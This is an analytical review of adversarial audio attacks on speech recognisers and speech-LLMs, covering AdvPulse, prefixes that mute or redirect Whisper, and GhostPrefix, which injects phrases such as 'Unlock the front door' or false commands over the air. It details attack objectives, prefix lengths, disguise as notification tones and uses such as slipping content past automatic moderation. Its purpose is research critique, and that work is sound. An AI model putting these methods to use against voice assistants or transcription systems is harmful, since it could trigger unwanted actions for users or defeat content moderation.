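The pulse succeeded in 186 of 225 recordings, or 82.7%. If every recording were an independent trial, the margin of error would be about 5 percentage points either way. But the recordings came from only 15 clips, each played 15 times. The attack may fail every time on a clip with an unusually distinctive voice and succeed every time on one near the classifier's borderline. The 39 failures could be all 15 plays of two clips plus nine scattered misses, or they could be spread evenly over the 15 clips. Li and colleagues do not give results by clip, so it is unclear which happened.

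A standard formula shows how much this matters. If *N* recordings consist of *m* plays of each clip, they are worth roughly

$$N_{\text{effective}}=\frac{N}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent trials. Here ρ measures how alike the results for one clip are. It is 0 if they vary as much as results for different clips and 1 if all plays of a clip give the same result.

| ρ | Independent trials that 225 recordings are worth | Margin of error on 82.7% |
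|---|---|---|
| 0 | 225 | ±5 points |
| 0.1 | 94 | ±8 points |
| 0.3 | 43 | ±11 points |
| 1 | 15 | ±19 points |

Even the last row may be too generous, because each pulse appears in three clips. Each percentage comes from only five of the 90 pulses made for that system, and in the digital tests the success rates of the pulses for commands ranged from 86.1% to 100%.

The differences between the indoor set-ups therefore mean little. Attacks on the speaker recogniser succeeded 82.7% of the time in one office arrangement and 92.4% in the other, a difference of 22 failures, which two clips that failed repeatedly could produce. Li and colleagues also drew new pairs of labels for each set-up, so a different result may come from different pulses rather than a different position. Each figure for the car is based on five clips, so a single clip that failed every time would lower the success rate by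 20 points.

Repeating a clip tests timing, because each play had a different delay and different background noise. But, as in the digital tests, it adds almost no evidence that the pulse works on new voices. Playing 225 different clips once each would have tested that better, and plenty of recordings were available, at least for the commands. Fakih and colleagues came closer to this with AudioFool, recording about 90 minutes of speech under attack, enough for some 5,400 one-second clips.

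The live tests have less of this problem, because a person never says a word in quite the same way twice. But the main live test covers only 12 combinations of person and command, and a single man spoke in all the loudness and distance tests. His voice measured 60 to 62 dB at the phone in one and 74 to 78 dB in the other, and Li and colleagues do not explain the difference. A success rate of 64% could mean that the attack worked about two times in three on every command, or that it nearly always worked on three of the five and rarely on the other two.

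### Could the pulse have worked without the speech?

At five metres, the pulse had less than 1/500 of the voice's power but still produced the attacker's label in 31 of 50 attempts. Random errors would have produced that label about one time in nine. The pulse clearly had a specific effect on the classifier, but the tests do not show exactly what that effect was.

The pulse may have had most of its effect before and after the spoken word. A short word does not fill a one-second clip, and in the remaining time the pulse competes only with the background. This would explain why the voice level seemed to matter so little.

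Some of the successes may also have a simpler explanation. As Li and colleagues describe it, the classifier has ten labels, all command words, and none for silence or other sounds. It would therefore have to label even a pulse in an empty room as a command, such as "yes" or "no". If it usually chose the target, the app could have produced the attacker's command in response to the pulse alone. Whether this happened depends on how the app cut its continuous input into clips and which of its decisions counted, and the paper explains neither.

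A device that hears an extra command is different from one that mishears the person, because the person's own command might also go through, though the outcome may be equally bad for the victim. The digital tests show that a pulse can change the label of a clip with speech in it. For the live tests, Li and colleagues could have settled the matter by playing each pulse while nobody spoke. They don't report doing this, or playing the original birdsong over the speech at the same volume to see how many errors any chirp would cause.

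The choice of systems also made the attack easier. The command classifier is a small public example from TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning software. The speaker recogniser is also public, and nine of the ten people enrolled in it were aged 22 or 23. It always chose one of the ten and could not reject an unfamiliar voice. The attacker also had the weights of both systems. A commercial assistant would have a hidden model, a larger vocabulary and usually a wake word, and the tests don't show how well the pulses would work against one.

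### No independent retest

Nobody appears to have published an independent replication of AdvPulse's physical tests. Later papers mostly cite its results or compare its properties with those of their own methods. Sun and colleagues discuss its weak effect on long sentences, and Fakih and colleagues describe its training over random delays, but neither group reports running the attack.

In *Inaudible Adversarial Perturbation*, which presents an ultrasound attack, Li, Zeng and colleagues (2024) list AdvPulse's range as 2.7 metres. That is the distance in AdvPulse's main indoor tests and leaves out its partial success at five metres. For comparison, they reproduced the earlier attacks of Carlini and Wagner, Qin and colleagues, and Guo and colleagues, but not AdvPulse.

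Guo and colleagues came closest to a retest. They tried to make DeepSpeech2, an open-transcription recogniser, output 20 target sentences using short sounds of 250, 500 and 750 milliseconds. One of their baselines computes the sound over a long stretch of silent audio, an approach they attribute to AdvPulse. Even the longest sound changed fewer than two words on average. This agrees with Li and colleagues' own finding that the effect fades after two or three words in DeepSpeech. But the test was digital and used a different kind of system, so it neither confirms nor contradicts the success rates in the office, the bedroom and the car.

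## Muting Whisper with a sound played before speech

AdvPulse's short sounds lose their effect on DeepSpeech after two or three words, because DeepSpeech outputs a symbol for every later frame and those frames contain ordinary speech. Whisper instead produces text one token at a time and stops at the first end-of-text token, even if speech remains. In *Muting Whisper*, Raina, Ma and colleagues (2024) computed a 0.64-second sound that makes Whisper output this token first. When they inserted it at the start of a recording, Whisper nearly always returned an empty transcript.

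### How Whisper starts and stops

Whisper pads recordings shorter than its 30-second window with silence. Its decoder then extends a sequence of tokens. In the format Radford and colleagues designed, the first few tokens are settings, and the text follows in the same sequence.

| Token | What it marks | Where it usually comes from |
|---|---|---|
| First | start of the transcript | the program that runs Whisper |
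| Second | language, one of 99 | the program, or Whisper's language detection |
| Third | task: transcribe, or translate into English | the program |
| Fourth (optional) | no timestamps | the program |
| Following tokens | words, with start and end times unless the program turned them off | the decoder |
| Last | end of the text | the decoder |

Each new token depends on the earlier ones, so the task token strongly influences the text that follows, but the design doesn't force the text to match it.

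Whisper also has a token for the absence of speech, which it learned from training segments without speech. A transcript can therefore be empty either because Whisper detects no speech or because it produces the end token before any words. Raina and colleagues checked that their altered recordings never triggered the no-speech detection, so their sound works by making Whisper produce the end token first.

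### Random noise and computed noise

Whisper is robust to ordinary noise but not to adversarial sounds, as Olivier and Raj (2022) showed in *There is more than one kind of robustness*. When they added white noise as powerful as the speech, the large version of Whisper had a word error rate of 32.6%, compared with 89.1% for a model of similar design trained on far less speech. They then computed a separate perturbation for each of 75 recordings, with one ten-thousandth of the speech's power (an SNR of 40 dB between speech and perturbation). These perturbations gave the same version of Whisper an error rate of 34.1%, about as high as with white noise 10,000 times as powerful.

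Olivier and Raj also tried to make Whisper output "OK Google, browse to evil.com". This worked for 9 to 17 of the 17 recordings, depending on the version of Whisper. The first token was the hardest to change, so they gave it twice the weight of the other tokens in the loss.

One of their attacks was universal. They computed a single 30-second perturbation from 70 sentences in seven languages to make Whisper mistake the language for Serbian. On new sentences, it raised the word error rate by 20 to 40 percentage points in every language. Unlike Raina and colleagues' sound, the perturbation had to cover the whole segment.

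### The 0.64-second sound

Let δ be the attacker's sound, *x*<sub>j</sub> the training recordings and ⊕ the joining of two sounds end to end. With full access to Whisper's weights, the attacker looks for

$$\max_{\delta}\ \sum_j \log P\big(\text{first token}=\text{end}\mid \delta\oplus x_j\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad |\delta[s]|\le 0.02\ \text{for every sample } s$$

The largest value a sample can have is 1, so the cap keeps the sound's peak 34 dB below the maximum. Raina and colleagues used 2,864 recordings from the LibriSpeech audiobook collection to compute a separate sound for each of eight versions of Whisper, ranging from "tiny", with 39 million parameters, to "medium", with 769 million. The calculation took about half an hour on one graphics processor for tiny and more than eight hours for medium.

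In tests of the sounds on 2,939 other LibriSpeech recordings, the share of empty transcripts ranged from 97.8% for Whisper's multilingual medium version to 99.7% for its English-only tiny version. A random sound in the same position produced no empty transcripts.

The recordings that the sound failed to mute were mostly long. On Whisper medium, their transcripts averaged 43 words without the attack, compared with 17 for the other recordings. The sound still shortened them to an average of 25 words, mainly by making Whisper leave words out.

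In 2021, Lu and colleagues made the encoder-decoder recogniser LAS return empty transcripts, using a four-second prefix that worked on more than 99% of recordings. Muting was therefore not new when Raina and colleagues called it a targeted objective "not before considered". *Muting Whisper* shows that a much shorter sound works on a widely used recogniser trained on far more varied speech.

The paper is less convincing on whether people would notice the sound. Its energy is spread fairly evenly over the frequencies, so it probably resembles static, but Raina and colleagues report no listening test. They also point out that background noise could stop a very quiet sound from working in practice.

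### Why the effect does not fade

A CTC recogniser returns an empty transcript only if every frame gives a blank, and five seconds of speech after the sound make 250 frames in DeepSpeech. Even if the attacker could raise the probability of a blank to 99% in each, the probability of 250 blanks would be only

$$0.99^{250}\approx 0.08$$

Muting Whisper depends only on the first token it generates. If the end token has a probability of 99% at the first step, so does the empty transcript. The encoder still receives the speech, but the decoder stops before producing any words.

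The speech can still influence that first step, because the decoder can draw on any part of the segment. Raina and colleagues calculated how strongly small changes in the prefix and in the speech would alter the first token's probability. For recordings that the sound muted on Whisper medium, the first token depended mostly on the prefix, with an average sensitivity of 3,371 to the prefix and 143 to the speech. When the sound failed to mute the speech, the averages were 314 and 803.

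A prefix can also control more than one token, because changing the first tokens affects later ones even after the sound has stopped. Liu and colleagues used this to make recognisers output a complete false sentence followed by the end token. In digital tests, the transcript exactly matched the false sentence for 83.9% of recordings with Whisper large-v3 and 96.0% with its faster "turbo" version.

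### Other speech, other tasks, other models

Raina and colleagues computed their sounds on audiobooks, but the sounds also worked on TED talks, BBC broadcasts and short clips from Common Voice. In each case they muted more than 92% of recordings. They were much less reliable when the program told Whisper to translate foreign speech into English:

| Version of Whisper | English speech, transcribe | French, translate | German, translate | Russian, translate | Korean, translate |
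|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| tiny | 99.6% | 99.9% | 94.6% | 96.8% | 94.2% |
| base | 99.5% | 73.1% | 70.0% | 34.1% | 7.9% |
| small | 98.7% | 53.4% | 59.1% | 39.2% | 65.7% |
| medium | 97.8% | 10.5% | 50.7% | 21.7% | 15.5% |

Raina and colleagues suggest that success falls as the language gets further from English. The results for tiny and base roughly fit this, but small was easier to mute for Korean than for any other language. The comparison also changes both the language and the task, so it cannot show which one made the sound less effective.

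The sounds did not transfer between versions of Whisper. A sound computed for tiny muted none of the recordings on base, small or medium, and one computed for medium muted none on the three smaller versions. Computing one sound against several versions at once helped only sometimes. With three English-only versions, the best of three runs muted tiny and base more than 98% of the time but never muted small.

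Raina and colleagues' explanation is that the end token has no natural sound. Every model has learned what "zoo" sounds like from recordings of people saying it, but each may associate the end token with something different. This is plausible, but their numerical test of it predicts poorly. The test compares models by where the end token lies among their internal representations of words. It rates four of the six pairs of multilingual versions as similar enough to share a muting sound, yet no sound transferred within these pairs in the directions they tried. It also suggests that the English-only tiny and base versions would not share a sound, but joint training found one for them.

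An attacker therefore has to know which version the victim runs. Raina and colleagues note that a defender could compare the transcripts of several different models, which would take several times as much computation.

### Making Whisper translate

Raina and Gales (2024), in *Controlling Whisper*, used a prefix to override the task setting. They told Whisper medium to transcribe French, and computed a sound that made it translate into English instead. Here the target is different for each recording. The program first obtains Whisper's own translation and then maximises the probability of that text:

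$$\max_{\delta}\ \sum_j \log P\big(\text{translation of }x_j\mid \delta\oplus x_j,\ \text{task}=\text{transcribe}\big)$$

They tried three strengths on new French recordings and used a language detector to measure how much of the output was English.

| Peak allowed | Length | Output in English |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.64 s | 42.9% |
| 0.2 | 0.64 s | 62.4% |
| 2.0 | 5.12 s | 98.2% |

The sound in the first row has the same limits as the muting sound but was far less successful, so changing Whisper's task is evidently harder than muting it. The limit in the last row is a peak of 2.0, twice what an ordinary audio file can hold. If the sound uses that extra range, saving it as an ordinary file would cut off its peaks, and Raina and Gales do not report whether it would still work.

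For almost every recording, Whisper's output was either entirely in English or entirely in French. A stronger sound increased the number of English outputs without producing mixtures. This fits the way the decoder works, since each English word it produces makes the next word more likely to be English.

The strong version also worked on German, Russian and Korean, with at least 95% of the output in English. Translations from French scored as well as Whisper's normal ones on BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation. Translations from the other languages scored lower, partly because Whisper added words that nobody had said. The translations of 167 Russian recordings began with "however, it is clear", compared with only one without the attack. Raina and Gales suspect that Whisper was transcribing the prefix as these words.

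### The sound has to open the segment

The timing of a prefix still matters, even though it doesn't have to line up with a particular word. In both studies, the sound filled the first samples that Whisper received, and the speech followed immediately. The researchers could arrange this exactly because both tests were digital.

Wong and Shen (2025), in *Whisper Smarter, not Harder*, retested muting on the English-only tiny and small versions of Whisper. They varied the position of the sound over the first second and found that it worked best at the very start. The sound could also be shorter and quieter than Raina and colleagues' version, at about 0.4 seconds long and a quarter of the peak. In a comparison on 250 recordings, muting succeeded 93.3% of the time on tiny and 94.3% on small. Most of their results come from single runs, so small differences between settings mean little.

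They also tried a looser goal, which only requires the end token to come early. The results contradict one another. For the small model, one table gives 99.5% empty transcripts but an average length about the same as without an attack, while another gives 22.5% empty. Wong and Shen acknowledge that the calculation for this model did not settle on a solution.

In a live conversation, an attacker can't easily time the sound to the start of a window. Whisper transcribes a long recording in 30-second windows and sets the start of each new window from the timestamps in its own output, so the timing depends on what people have said. If the sound arrives mid-window, the decoder would normally transcribe the words before it first. A sound played at the start of a window is present only in that window, so the attacker would probably have to repeat it for the next. Many systems also run a separate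 speech detector before Whisper, which might remove the sound.

None of this affects an attacker who controls the recording. Raina and colleagues give the example of someone who uploads hate speech and wants to hide it from automatic moderation. That person can put the sound at the start of the file, much as in the digital tests. A speaker could do the same to protect a private recording from automatic transcription. For live speech, the digital results don't show whether the sound still works when played in a room, which Liu and colleagues later tested with their own prefixes.

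### Speech models built on language models

*Universal Acoustic Adversarial Attacks for Flexible Control of Speech-LLMs* (Ma, Qian and colleagues, 2025) extended both attacks to models that use a large language model as the decoder. These models take a written instruction along with the sound. Qwen2-Audio combines the encoder of Whisper large-v3 with a language model of about seven billion parameters, and IBM's Granite-Speech combines a different encoder with a language model of eight billion parameters.

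The table shows the share of LibriSpeech recordings that each prefix muted. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at every step, while beam search compares several possible transcripts, here five.

| Length of prefix | Qwen2-Audio, greedy | Qwen2-Audio, beam | Granite-Speech, greedy | Granite-Speech, beam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.64 s | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| 1.6 s | 95.5% | 95.8% | 74.0% | 17.3% |
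| 3.2 s | 100.0% | 99.9% | 98.5% | 46.0% |
| 6.4 s | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 81.1% |

Ma and colleagues attribute the need for a longer sound to the size of these models. Granite-Speech resisted the attack better under beam search because its default settings favour longer transcripts and so penalise an early end token. Even so, the 3.2-second prefix raised the word error rate from 3.3% to 58.4%, although fewer than half the transcripts were empty.

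Their tests also change the task and the language separately, whereas Raina and colleagues' translation test changed both at once. The sound for Qwen2-Audio was computed on English speech with an instruction to transcribe. It still muted 99.7% of English LibriSpeech recordings when the instruction was to translate into French, but only 74.0% of German recordings with the original instruction. For this model at least, changing the language weakened the attack more than changing the task.

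Another prefix made Qwen2-Audio transcribe the English speech when the instruction was to translate it into French. Its word error rate was 6.3%, close to the 5.2% it achieved when the instruction was to transcribe.

Ma and colleagues then made the muting selective. One prefix silenced 92.2% of recordings of women and 14.7% of those of men. Another silenced 85.4% of English recordings and none of the French ones. The attacker does not need to know who is speaking, because the model's representation of the voice or language determines whether it outputs the end token first. A fault that affects only some speakers could also be harder for an operator to spot than one that silences everybody.

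### Repairs and newer recognisers

Whisper is still widely used four years after its release, which makes it an attractive target. In *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*, Zolkepli (2026) reports about 4.6 million monthly downloads of large-v3, compared with 568,000 for NVIDIA's newer Parakeet, which he calls the nearest open rival. However, BarzanAI's list shows far more than 568,000 downloads for Qwen3-ASR-1.7B.

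Zolkepli studied the opposite fault, in which Whisper writes text when nobody has spoken. Whisper large-v3 output words for 61.9% of 42 clips of quiet background noise and 89.9% of 1,168 clips of other non-speech sounds. Silence therefore does not reliably stop Whisper from writing, which suggests that a muting sound does more than imitate silence. However, Raina and colleagues did not test the large versions of Whisper.

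Whisper's built-in safeguards are not designed to detect muting either. For long recordings, the program repeats the decoding with more randomness if the text is very repetitive or its tokens have a low average probability. An empty transcript is not repetitive, and a good muting sound gives the end token a high probability. Some other software for running Whisper omits these checks.

Further training can change when Whisper stops transcribing. Zolkepli trained it on both audio without speech and synthetic speech containing the phrases it tends to invent. The best model produced words for only 2.4% of the quiet clips and recognised more of the phrases when a synthetic voice spoke them. But another group's earlier model, trained on non-speech audio but not on such phrases, returned nothing for 58% of clips of repeated speech. A model that outputs nothing too readily might also be easier to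 mute, but Zolkepli did not test any of the models against a muting sound.

The newer recognisers probably differ in how vulnerable they are to these attacks. Parakeet is a transducer, and Lu and colleagues' four-second prefix muted an older transducer less than half the time. Recognisers whose decoders write one token at a time are more like Whisper. In digital tests, Liu and colleagues made two versions of Meta's Omnilingual ASR with such decoders output a false sentence about 91.5% of the time. None of these prefix studies includes Cohere's Transcribe or Qwen3-ASR, two of the most accurate open models of 2026.

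Newer designs do not remove the wider problem of adversarial sounds either. *Speech Tokenizers are Vulnerable* (2026) describes an attack that alters the speech itself instead of adding a sound before it. Even after a program had removed noise from the altered recordings, the word error rate was 96.8% for Whisper and 42.9% for VibeVoice-ASR, a more recent recogniser.

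## GhostPrefix: changing open transcription over the air

Raina and colleagues tested their muting sounds, which make Whisper produce an empty transcript, only in audio files. With GhostPrefix, Liu and colleagues played prefixes from a loudspeaker while a laptop transcribed speech from another source. Depending on how the attacker computes it, a GhostPrefix sound adds a phrase before the person's words, replaces them with a false sentence, or garbles the transcript.

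The attacker needs the recogniser's weights and computes a separate sound for each recogniser and each phrase. The sounds in the digital tests lasted from half a second to three seconds. Liu and colleagues wanted each sound to work on any English speech by any speaker.

### Three aims and their losses

With δ, *x* and ⊕ as in the muting attack, an attacker who wants to insert a phrase *p* minimises

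$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\ell\big(f(\delta\oplus x),\;p\,\Vert\,f(x)\big)\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad|\delta[s]|\le\varepsilon\ \text{for every sample } s$$

Here *f*(*x*) is the recogniser's own transcript of the undisturbed clip, and ‖ joins two texts. Suppose the phrase is "give me a wrong answer" and the clip contains "the ship left at noon". The loss is lowest when the recogniser outputs "give me a wrong answer the ship left at noon". Because the target includes the real words, changing them in the output raises the loss.

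To replace the transcript, the attacker uses the same false sentence *t* as the target for every clip:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\ell\big(f(\delta\oplus x),\;t\big)\Big]$$

In an encoder-decoder recogniser, this works like Raina and colleagues' muting attack, except that the decoder outputs the false sentence before the end token.

Garbling has no target text. One option is to raise the loss of the undisturbed transcript, as Neekhara and colleagues did. Liu and colleagues tried this and found that it worked on some smaller versions of Whisper but hardly at all on the largest ones. They then ignored the text and maximised the change in the encoder's output:

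$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\mathrm{MSE}\big(h(\delta\oplus x),\;h(x)\big)\Big]$$

where *h* is the series of vectors that the encoder passes to the decoder, and MSE is the mean squared difference between two such series. The word error rate rose from 16.4% to 103.4% for Whisper large-v3 and from 7.5% to 101.3% for its faster "turbo" version.

The new loss is a crude measure of harm. A prefix delays the speech, so even half a second of silence would shift each word's vectors 25 places later in Whisper's encoder and produce a large difference. But the optimisation clearly found something more damaging than a delay. *Breaking Audio Large Language Models by Attacking Only the Encoder* describes a universal attack that also works through the encoder's output, but steers it toward a chosen target.

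### Preparing the sound for playback

For the over-the-air tests, the program distorts the prefix in four ways at each step of the optimisation:

1. It adds between zero and two seconds of silence before the sound, and a separately chosen amount after it. The silence allows for a recording that starts early and a person who doesn't speak at once.
2. It convolves the result with one of 271 measured room impulse responses.
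3. It applies a band-pass filter with random limits. The lower limit is between 1 and 1,000 Hz and the upper between 4,000 and 8,000 Hz. AdvPulse's filter had fixed limits, which covers less variety in loudspeakers and microphones.
4. It adds Gaussian noise 20 to 25 dB weaker than the prefix.

In training, the program appends clean speech to the distorted prefix, so neither the prefix nor its echoes overlap the words. In a real room, the echoes of a prefix played just before a word would overlap that word.

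The impulse responses come from a survey by Traer and McDermott (2016), in *Statistics of natural reverberation enable perceptual separation of sound and space*. They texted seven volunteers 24 times a day for two weeks to ask where they were, then visited the places with a loudspeaker and a recorder. They could measure 271 of the 301 places, including offices, restaurants, bathrooms, streets and forests. This is a better sample of everyday surroundings than a few laboratory rooms. But the loudspeaker and recorder stood 1.5 metres apart in all but three very small spaces, so the impulse responses cover many places but little variation in distance.

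Liu and colleagues also disguised the sounds. Each prefix starts as a phone notification tone for use indoors or a car horn for use in a vehicle, and the program penalises departures from that template. The limit ε now applies to the difference from the template, so the whole prefix can be as loud as an ordinary notification.

### Results in digital tests

The digital tests covered 13 recognisers from four families. Liu and colleagues computed the prefixes on LibriSpeech's development recordings and tested them on its test recordings. The inserted phrase was "Give me a wrong answer", and an attempt succeeded if the transcript began with it. For replacement, the target was "OK Google, browse to evil.com", which is close to Olivier and Raj's, and the transcript had to match it exactly.

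| Recognisers | Insertion success | Word error rate in the rest of the transcript | Replacement success | Word error rate when garbled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| wav2vec 2.0, three CTC versions | 94.2–99.9% | 1.1–4.4% | not reported | not reported |
| Omnilingual ASR, two CTC versions | 99.6–99.8% | 2.2–3.9% | not reported | not reported |
| Omnilingual ASR, two versions with a decoder | 99.9–100% | 2.0–2.1% | 91.5–91.8% | 151–181% |
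| Whisper, six versions | 92.1–99.7% | 10.3–20.8% | 83.9–99.6% | 100–103% |

Insertion succeeded 97.6% of the time on average. For replacement, Liu and colleagues report an average of 93.4%, but their eight individual results average 94.4%. Large-v3 was the hardest version of Whisper to control, even though it had the longest prefix, at three seconds.

The third column compares each transcript with the recogniser's own undisturbed one, so ordinary recognition errors don't count. On average, the error rate was about 15% for Whisper and 3% for the other recognisers. Liu and colleagues describe the rest of the transcript as "largely undisturbed", which is hard to reconcile with one error for every five words on Whisper turbo. However, their appendix gives 5.5% for what appears to be the same sound. Formatting is one possible explanation, since Whisper writes capitals and punctuation, and a new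 opening sentence can change both without changing any words.

The garbling results for Whisper are all close to 100%, which is also the score of an empty transcript, so many of these prefixes may have made Whisper output nothing or only a few wrong words. The Omnilingual versions, however, must have caused many invented words to produce rates of 151% and 181%.

### Why insertion works where replacement fails

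Lu and colleagues had tried to make a CTC recogniser output only "thank you" with a four-second prefix, and almost never succeeded. Liu and colleagues got the same kind of recogniser to insert their phrase more than 94% of the time. The results are compatible because Lu and colleagues needed every frame of the speech after the prefix to produce a blank. To insert a phrase, the attacker has to control only the frames that contain the prefix, and the later frames should produce their normal output.

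If this explanation is right, the prefix must be long enough to hold the phrase. Liu and colleagues varied its length and measured how often the phrase appeared:

| Length of prefix | wav2vec 2.0 base | wav2vec 2.0 large (self-trained) | Whisper base | Whisper turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 s | 94.9% | 99.97% | 99.5% | 98.0% |
| 1.0 s | 94.2% | 99.9% | 98.7% | 93.1% |
| 0.75 s | 92.4% | 99.4% | 92.8% | 59.3% |
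| 0.5 s | 7.6% | 89.6% | 45.5% | 8.3% |
| 0.25 s | 0% | 0% | 0.2% | 0% |

The two versions of wav2vec 2.0 output one symbol per frame, or about every 20 milliseconds, and "give me a wrong answer" has 22 characters including spaces. A quarter of a second is too short because it contains only about 12 frames. Half a second contains about 25, so nearly every frame has to output a new character, and only the stronger model did this reliably. Whisper's decoder can produce any number of tokens from a short sound, but it also failed at a quarter of a second.

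Liu and colleagues present insertion, replacement and garbling as the aims of a single framework for several recogniser designs, but they report results for the last two only on the eight recognisers with decoders. The evidence that GhostPrefix works across designs therefore comes entirely from insertion.

Lu and colleagues had already used a universal prefix to replace transcripts produced by LAS. GhostPrefix extends the attack to widely used recognisers, uses shorter sounds and, most importantly, plays them over the air.

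The two aims also differ in what an attacker gains over ordinary speech. A person in the room, or a loudspeaker playing a recorded voice, can insert "give me a wrong answer" by saying it. An adversarial insertion is useful to the attacker only if it is disguised well enough that people nearby don't hear the phrase. Replacement does something that a spoken phrase can't, because the recogniser would normally transcribe both the phrase and the speech after it.

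### Two rooms and a car

Liu and colleagues tested Whisper base, Whisper turbo and the smallest Omnilingual version with a decoder over the air. None of these is a CTC recogniser, so insertion into CTC transcripts has been shown only digitally. Indoors, a phone played the speech, a portable loudspeaker played the prefix and a MacBook recorded both. In a 2015 Toyota Camry, the car's own loudspeakers played the speech, a portable loudspeaker near the driver's seat played the prefix and the MacBook recorded from the passenger seat.

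The indoor insertion tests used five phrases, including "Do not respond" and "Unlock the front door". The replacement targets were "Disable the alarm", "You're fired" and "Make a purchase". These are shorter than the digital target, which probably made the task easier, since Lu and colleagues found that success falls as the target gets longer.

| Place | Average noise | Insertion, Whisper base | Insertion, Whisper turbo | Insertion, Omnilingual | Replacement, Whisper base | Replacement, Omnilingual |
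|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 42.0 dB | 92% | 91% | 95% | 90% | 96.7% |
| Studio flat | 59.8 dB | 90% | 84% | 92% | 85% | 91.7% |
| Car, engine off | 45.5 dB | 97% | – | 100% | – | 96.7% |
| Car, idling | 49.8 dB | 100% | – | 96.7% | – | 93.3% |
| Car, 40 to 50 mph | 66.5 dB | 83.3% | – | 76.7% | – | 73.3% |

The averages, which weight every cell of the table equally, are 91.5% for insertion and 89.5% for replacement. Dashes mark combinations without a result. Whisper turbo has no replacement result anywhere, and Whisper base has none in the car. Liu and colleagues do not explain the gaps. They also report no over-the-air tests of garbling, which they considered less realistic.

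These success rates are high for open transcription. Unlike Yakura and Sakuma's sounds, GhostPrefix's sounds had to work with speech that was not used to compute them.

However, the tests used very little of that speech. Each indoor insertion figure comes from 100 recordings, made with five prefixes, two speech clips and ten plays of each pair. Each replacement figure comes from 60 recordings, also with two clips. Each in-car figure comes from 30 recordings, with one clip. The three results at 40 to 50 mph are 25, 23 and 22 successes out of 30, and the differences between them are too small to be meaningful. The drop from the parked car is more convincing because it appears in all three columns.

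In the office, the rest of Whisper base's transcript had a word error rate of 0.9%, compared with 12.7% in digital tests. This is odd, because playing audio in a room should not make the transcript more accurate. The small number of clips may also explain this difference, since the digital figure covers a whole test set and the office figure covers only two clips, which may have been easy to transcribe. The robust prefixes may also have left a gap before the first word, whereas in the digital tests the speech followed immediately.

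Liu and colleagues call their over-the-air results a lower bound because they didn't fit the impulse responses or the noise to the places where they tested. An attacker who did so might do better, particularly in a moving car. But in *Imperio*, adapting the simulated rooms to the real one didn't produce more complete successes than using general rooms. Other conditions of the GhostPrefix tests favoured the attacker, above all the position of the loudspeaker.

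### A loudspeaker beside the laptop

Indoors, the loudspeaker stood 20 cm from the laptop for insertion and 10 cm for replacement. Halving the distance raises the direct sound by about 6 dB, so the table's insertion and replacement figures are not quite comparable. Replacement did slightly worse on Whisper base despite its stronger signal. In AdvPulse's main indoor tests, the loudspeaker was much farther away, about 2.7 metres from the microphone.

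A short distance helps the attacker in two ways. One is that the microphone receives mostly direct sound, with few echoes. The level of the direct sound falls with distance, while the reflected sound is roughly equally loud throughout a room. The two are equal at what acousticians call the critical distance. For a source that radiates equally in all directions, this is approximately

$$d_c\approx 0.057\sqrt{\frac{V}{T_{60}}}$$

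in metres, where *V* is the room's volume in cubic metres and *T*<sub>60</sub> its reverberation time in seconds. The office measured 7.5 by 3.7 metres. If its ceiling was 2.7 metres high and its reverberation time half a second, the critical distance was about 0.7 metres. The ratio of direct to reflected sound at a distance *d* is then

$$20\log_{10}\frac{d_c}{d}$$

| Distance | Direct sound relative to reflected sound |
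|---|---|
| 0.1 m | +17 dB |
| 0.2 m | +11 dB |
| 1.5 m | −7 dB |
| 2.7 m | −12 dB |

Measurements in real rooms support the general pattern. In *Localizing nearby sound sources in a classroom*, Shinn-Cunningham, Kopco and Martin (2005) recorded impulse responses with a source 15 cm, 40 cm and one metre from a dummy head, and found relatively little reverberant energy from nearby sources. Echoes also mattered little at half a metre in Chen and colleagues' tests of *Metamorph*.

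The indoor tests therefore involved much less echo than the training, which used Traer and McDermott's impulse responses and so included the stronger reverberation of a source 1.5 metres away. A prefix trained on these responses may well tolerate more echo than there was at 10 or 20 cm. But Liu and colleagues report no tests with the loudspeaker farther away, so the distance at which the attack stops working indoors is unknown.

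A short distance also makes the prefix louder at the microphone. If the loudspeaker produces 60 dB at one metre, its direct sound is about 74 dB at 20 cm and 80 dB at 10 cm, well above the 60 dB of noise in the flat. At 2.7 metres it is about 51 dB, below the noise. This could explain why the flat's air conditioner, which made the room 18 dB noisier than the office, lowered success by only two to seven percentage points. Liu and colleagues do not give the volume of the prefix or the speech at the laptop, so their results can't be placed on the same scale as AdvPulse's.

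The car tests offer some evidence that the attack works at longer distances. A loudspeaker near the driver's seat was probably more than 20 cm from a laptop on the passenger seat, and the attack nearly always worked while the car was parked. But a car's small, upholstered interior echoes less than most rooms. On the road, both the level and the kind of noise may have affected the results, as Liu and colleagues observed that short clicks disrupted the prefixes while steady white noise barely affected them.

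In an office, a stranger's loudspeaker 10 cm from a laptop would be easy to notice. Liu and colleagues suggest that an attacker could instead play the sound into an online meeting or embed it in ordinary media. It might then play from a loudspeaker close to the victim's microphone, perhaps the laptop's own. They did not test this, and conferencing software often removes the computer's own output from the microphone signal, which could remove or damage the prefix.

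### Live conversation, and when to play the sound

The most realistic test used live speech. Two women and three men, aged 23 to 26, chose conversation topics from a list and spoke freely near a laptop running Whisper base. Liu and colleagues played five prefixes for insertion and five for replacement, ten times each:

5 people × 2 aims × 5 prefixes × 10 trials = 500 trials

They show the success rates in a chart, without exact numbers, and describe them as consistently high. This test uses much more varied speech than the one or two clips used in the other over-the-air tests, so it is better evidence that the prefixes are universal. But Whisper base is one of the smaller versions of Whisper, and it was easier to control than large-v3 in digital tests.

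Liu and colleagues add that neither the speakers nor their accents appeared in the training recordings. The claim about accents is doubtful for the two participants with American accents, because LibriSpeech contains many American readers. The two with Chinese accents are a better test of unfamiliar voices.

In this test, Liu and colleagues played the sound when someone began to speak or during a natural pause. An attacker can pick these moments by listening to the conversation, which takes far less precision than the sample-by-sample alignment of the earliest attacks. The paper calls the attack "truly synchronization-free", but choosing when to play the sound is still a form of timing.

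GhostPrefix and AdvPulse tolerate different kinds of delay, although the paper also presents GhostPrefix's tolerance as the stronger property. An AdvPulse sound can start in the middle of a word, while GhostPrefix's training always places the sound before the speech. The indoor tests with recorded speech used varying, uncontrolled delays, and Liu and colleagues do not break down the results by delay, so it is unknown how often a prefix works in the middle of a sentence.

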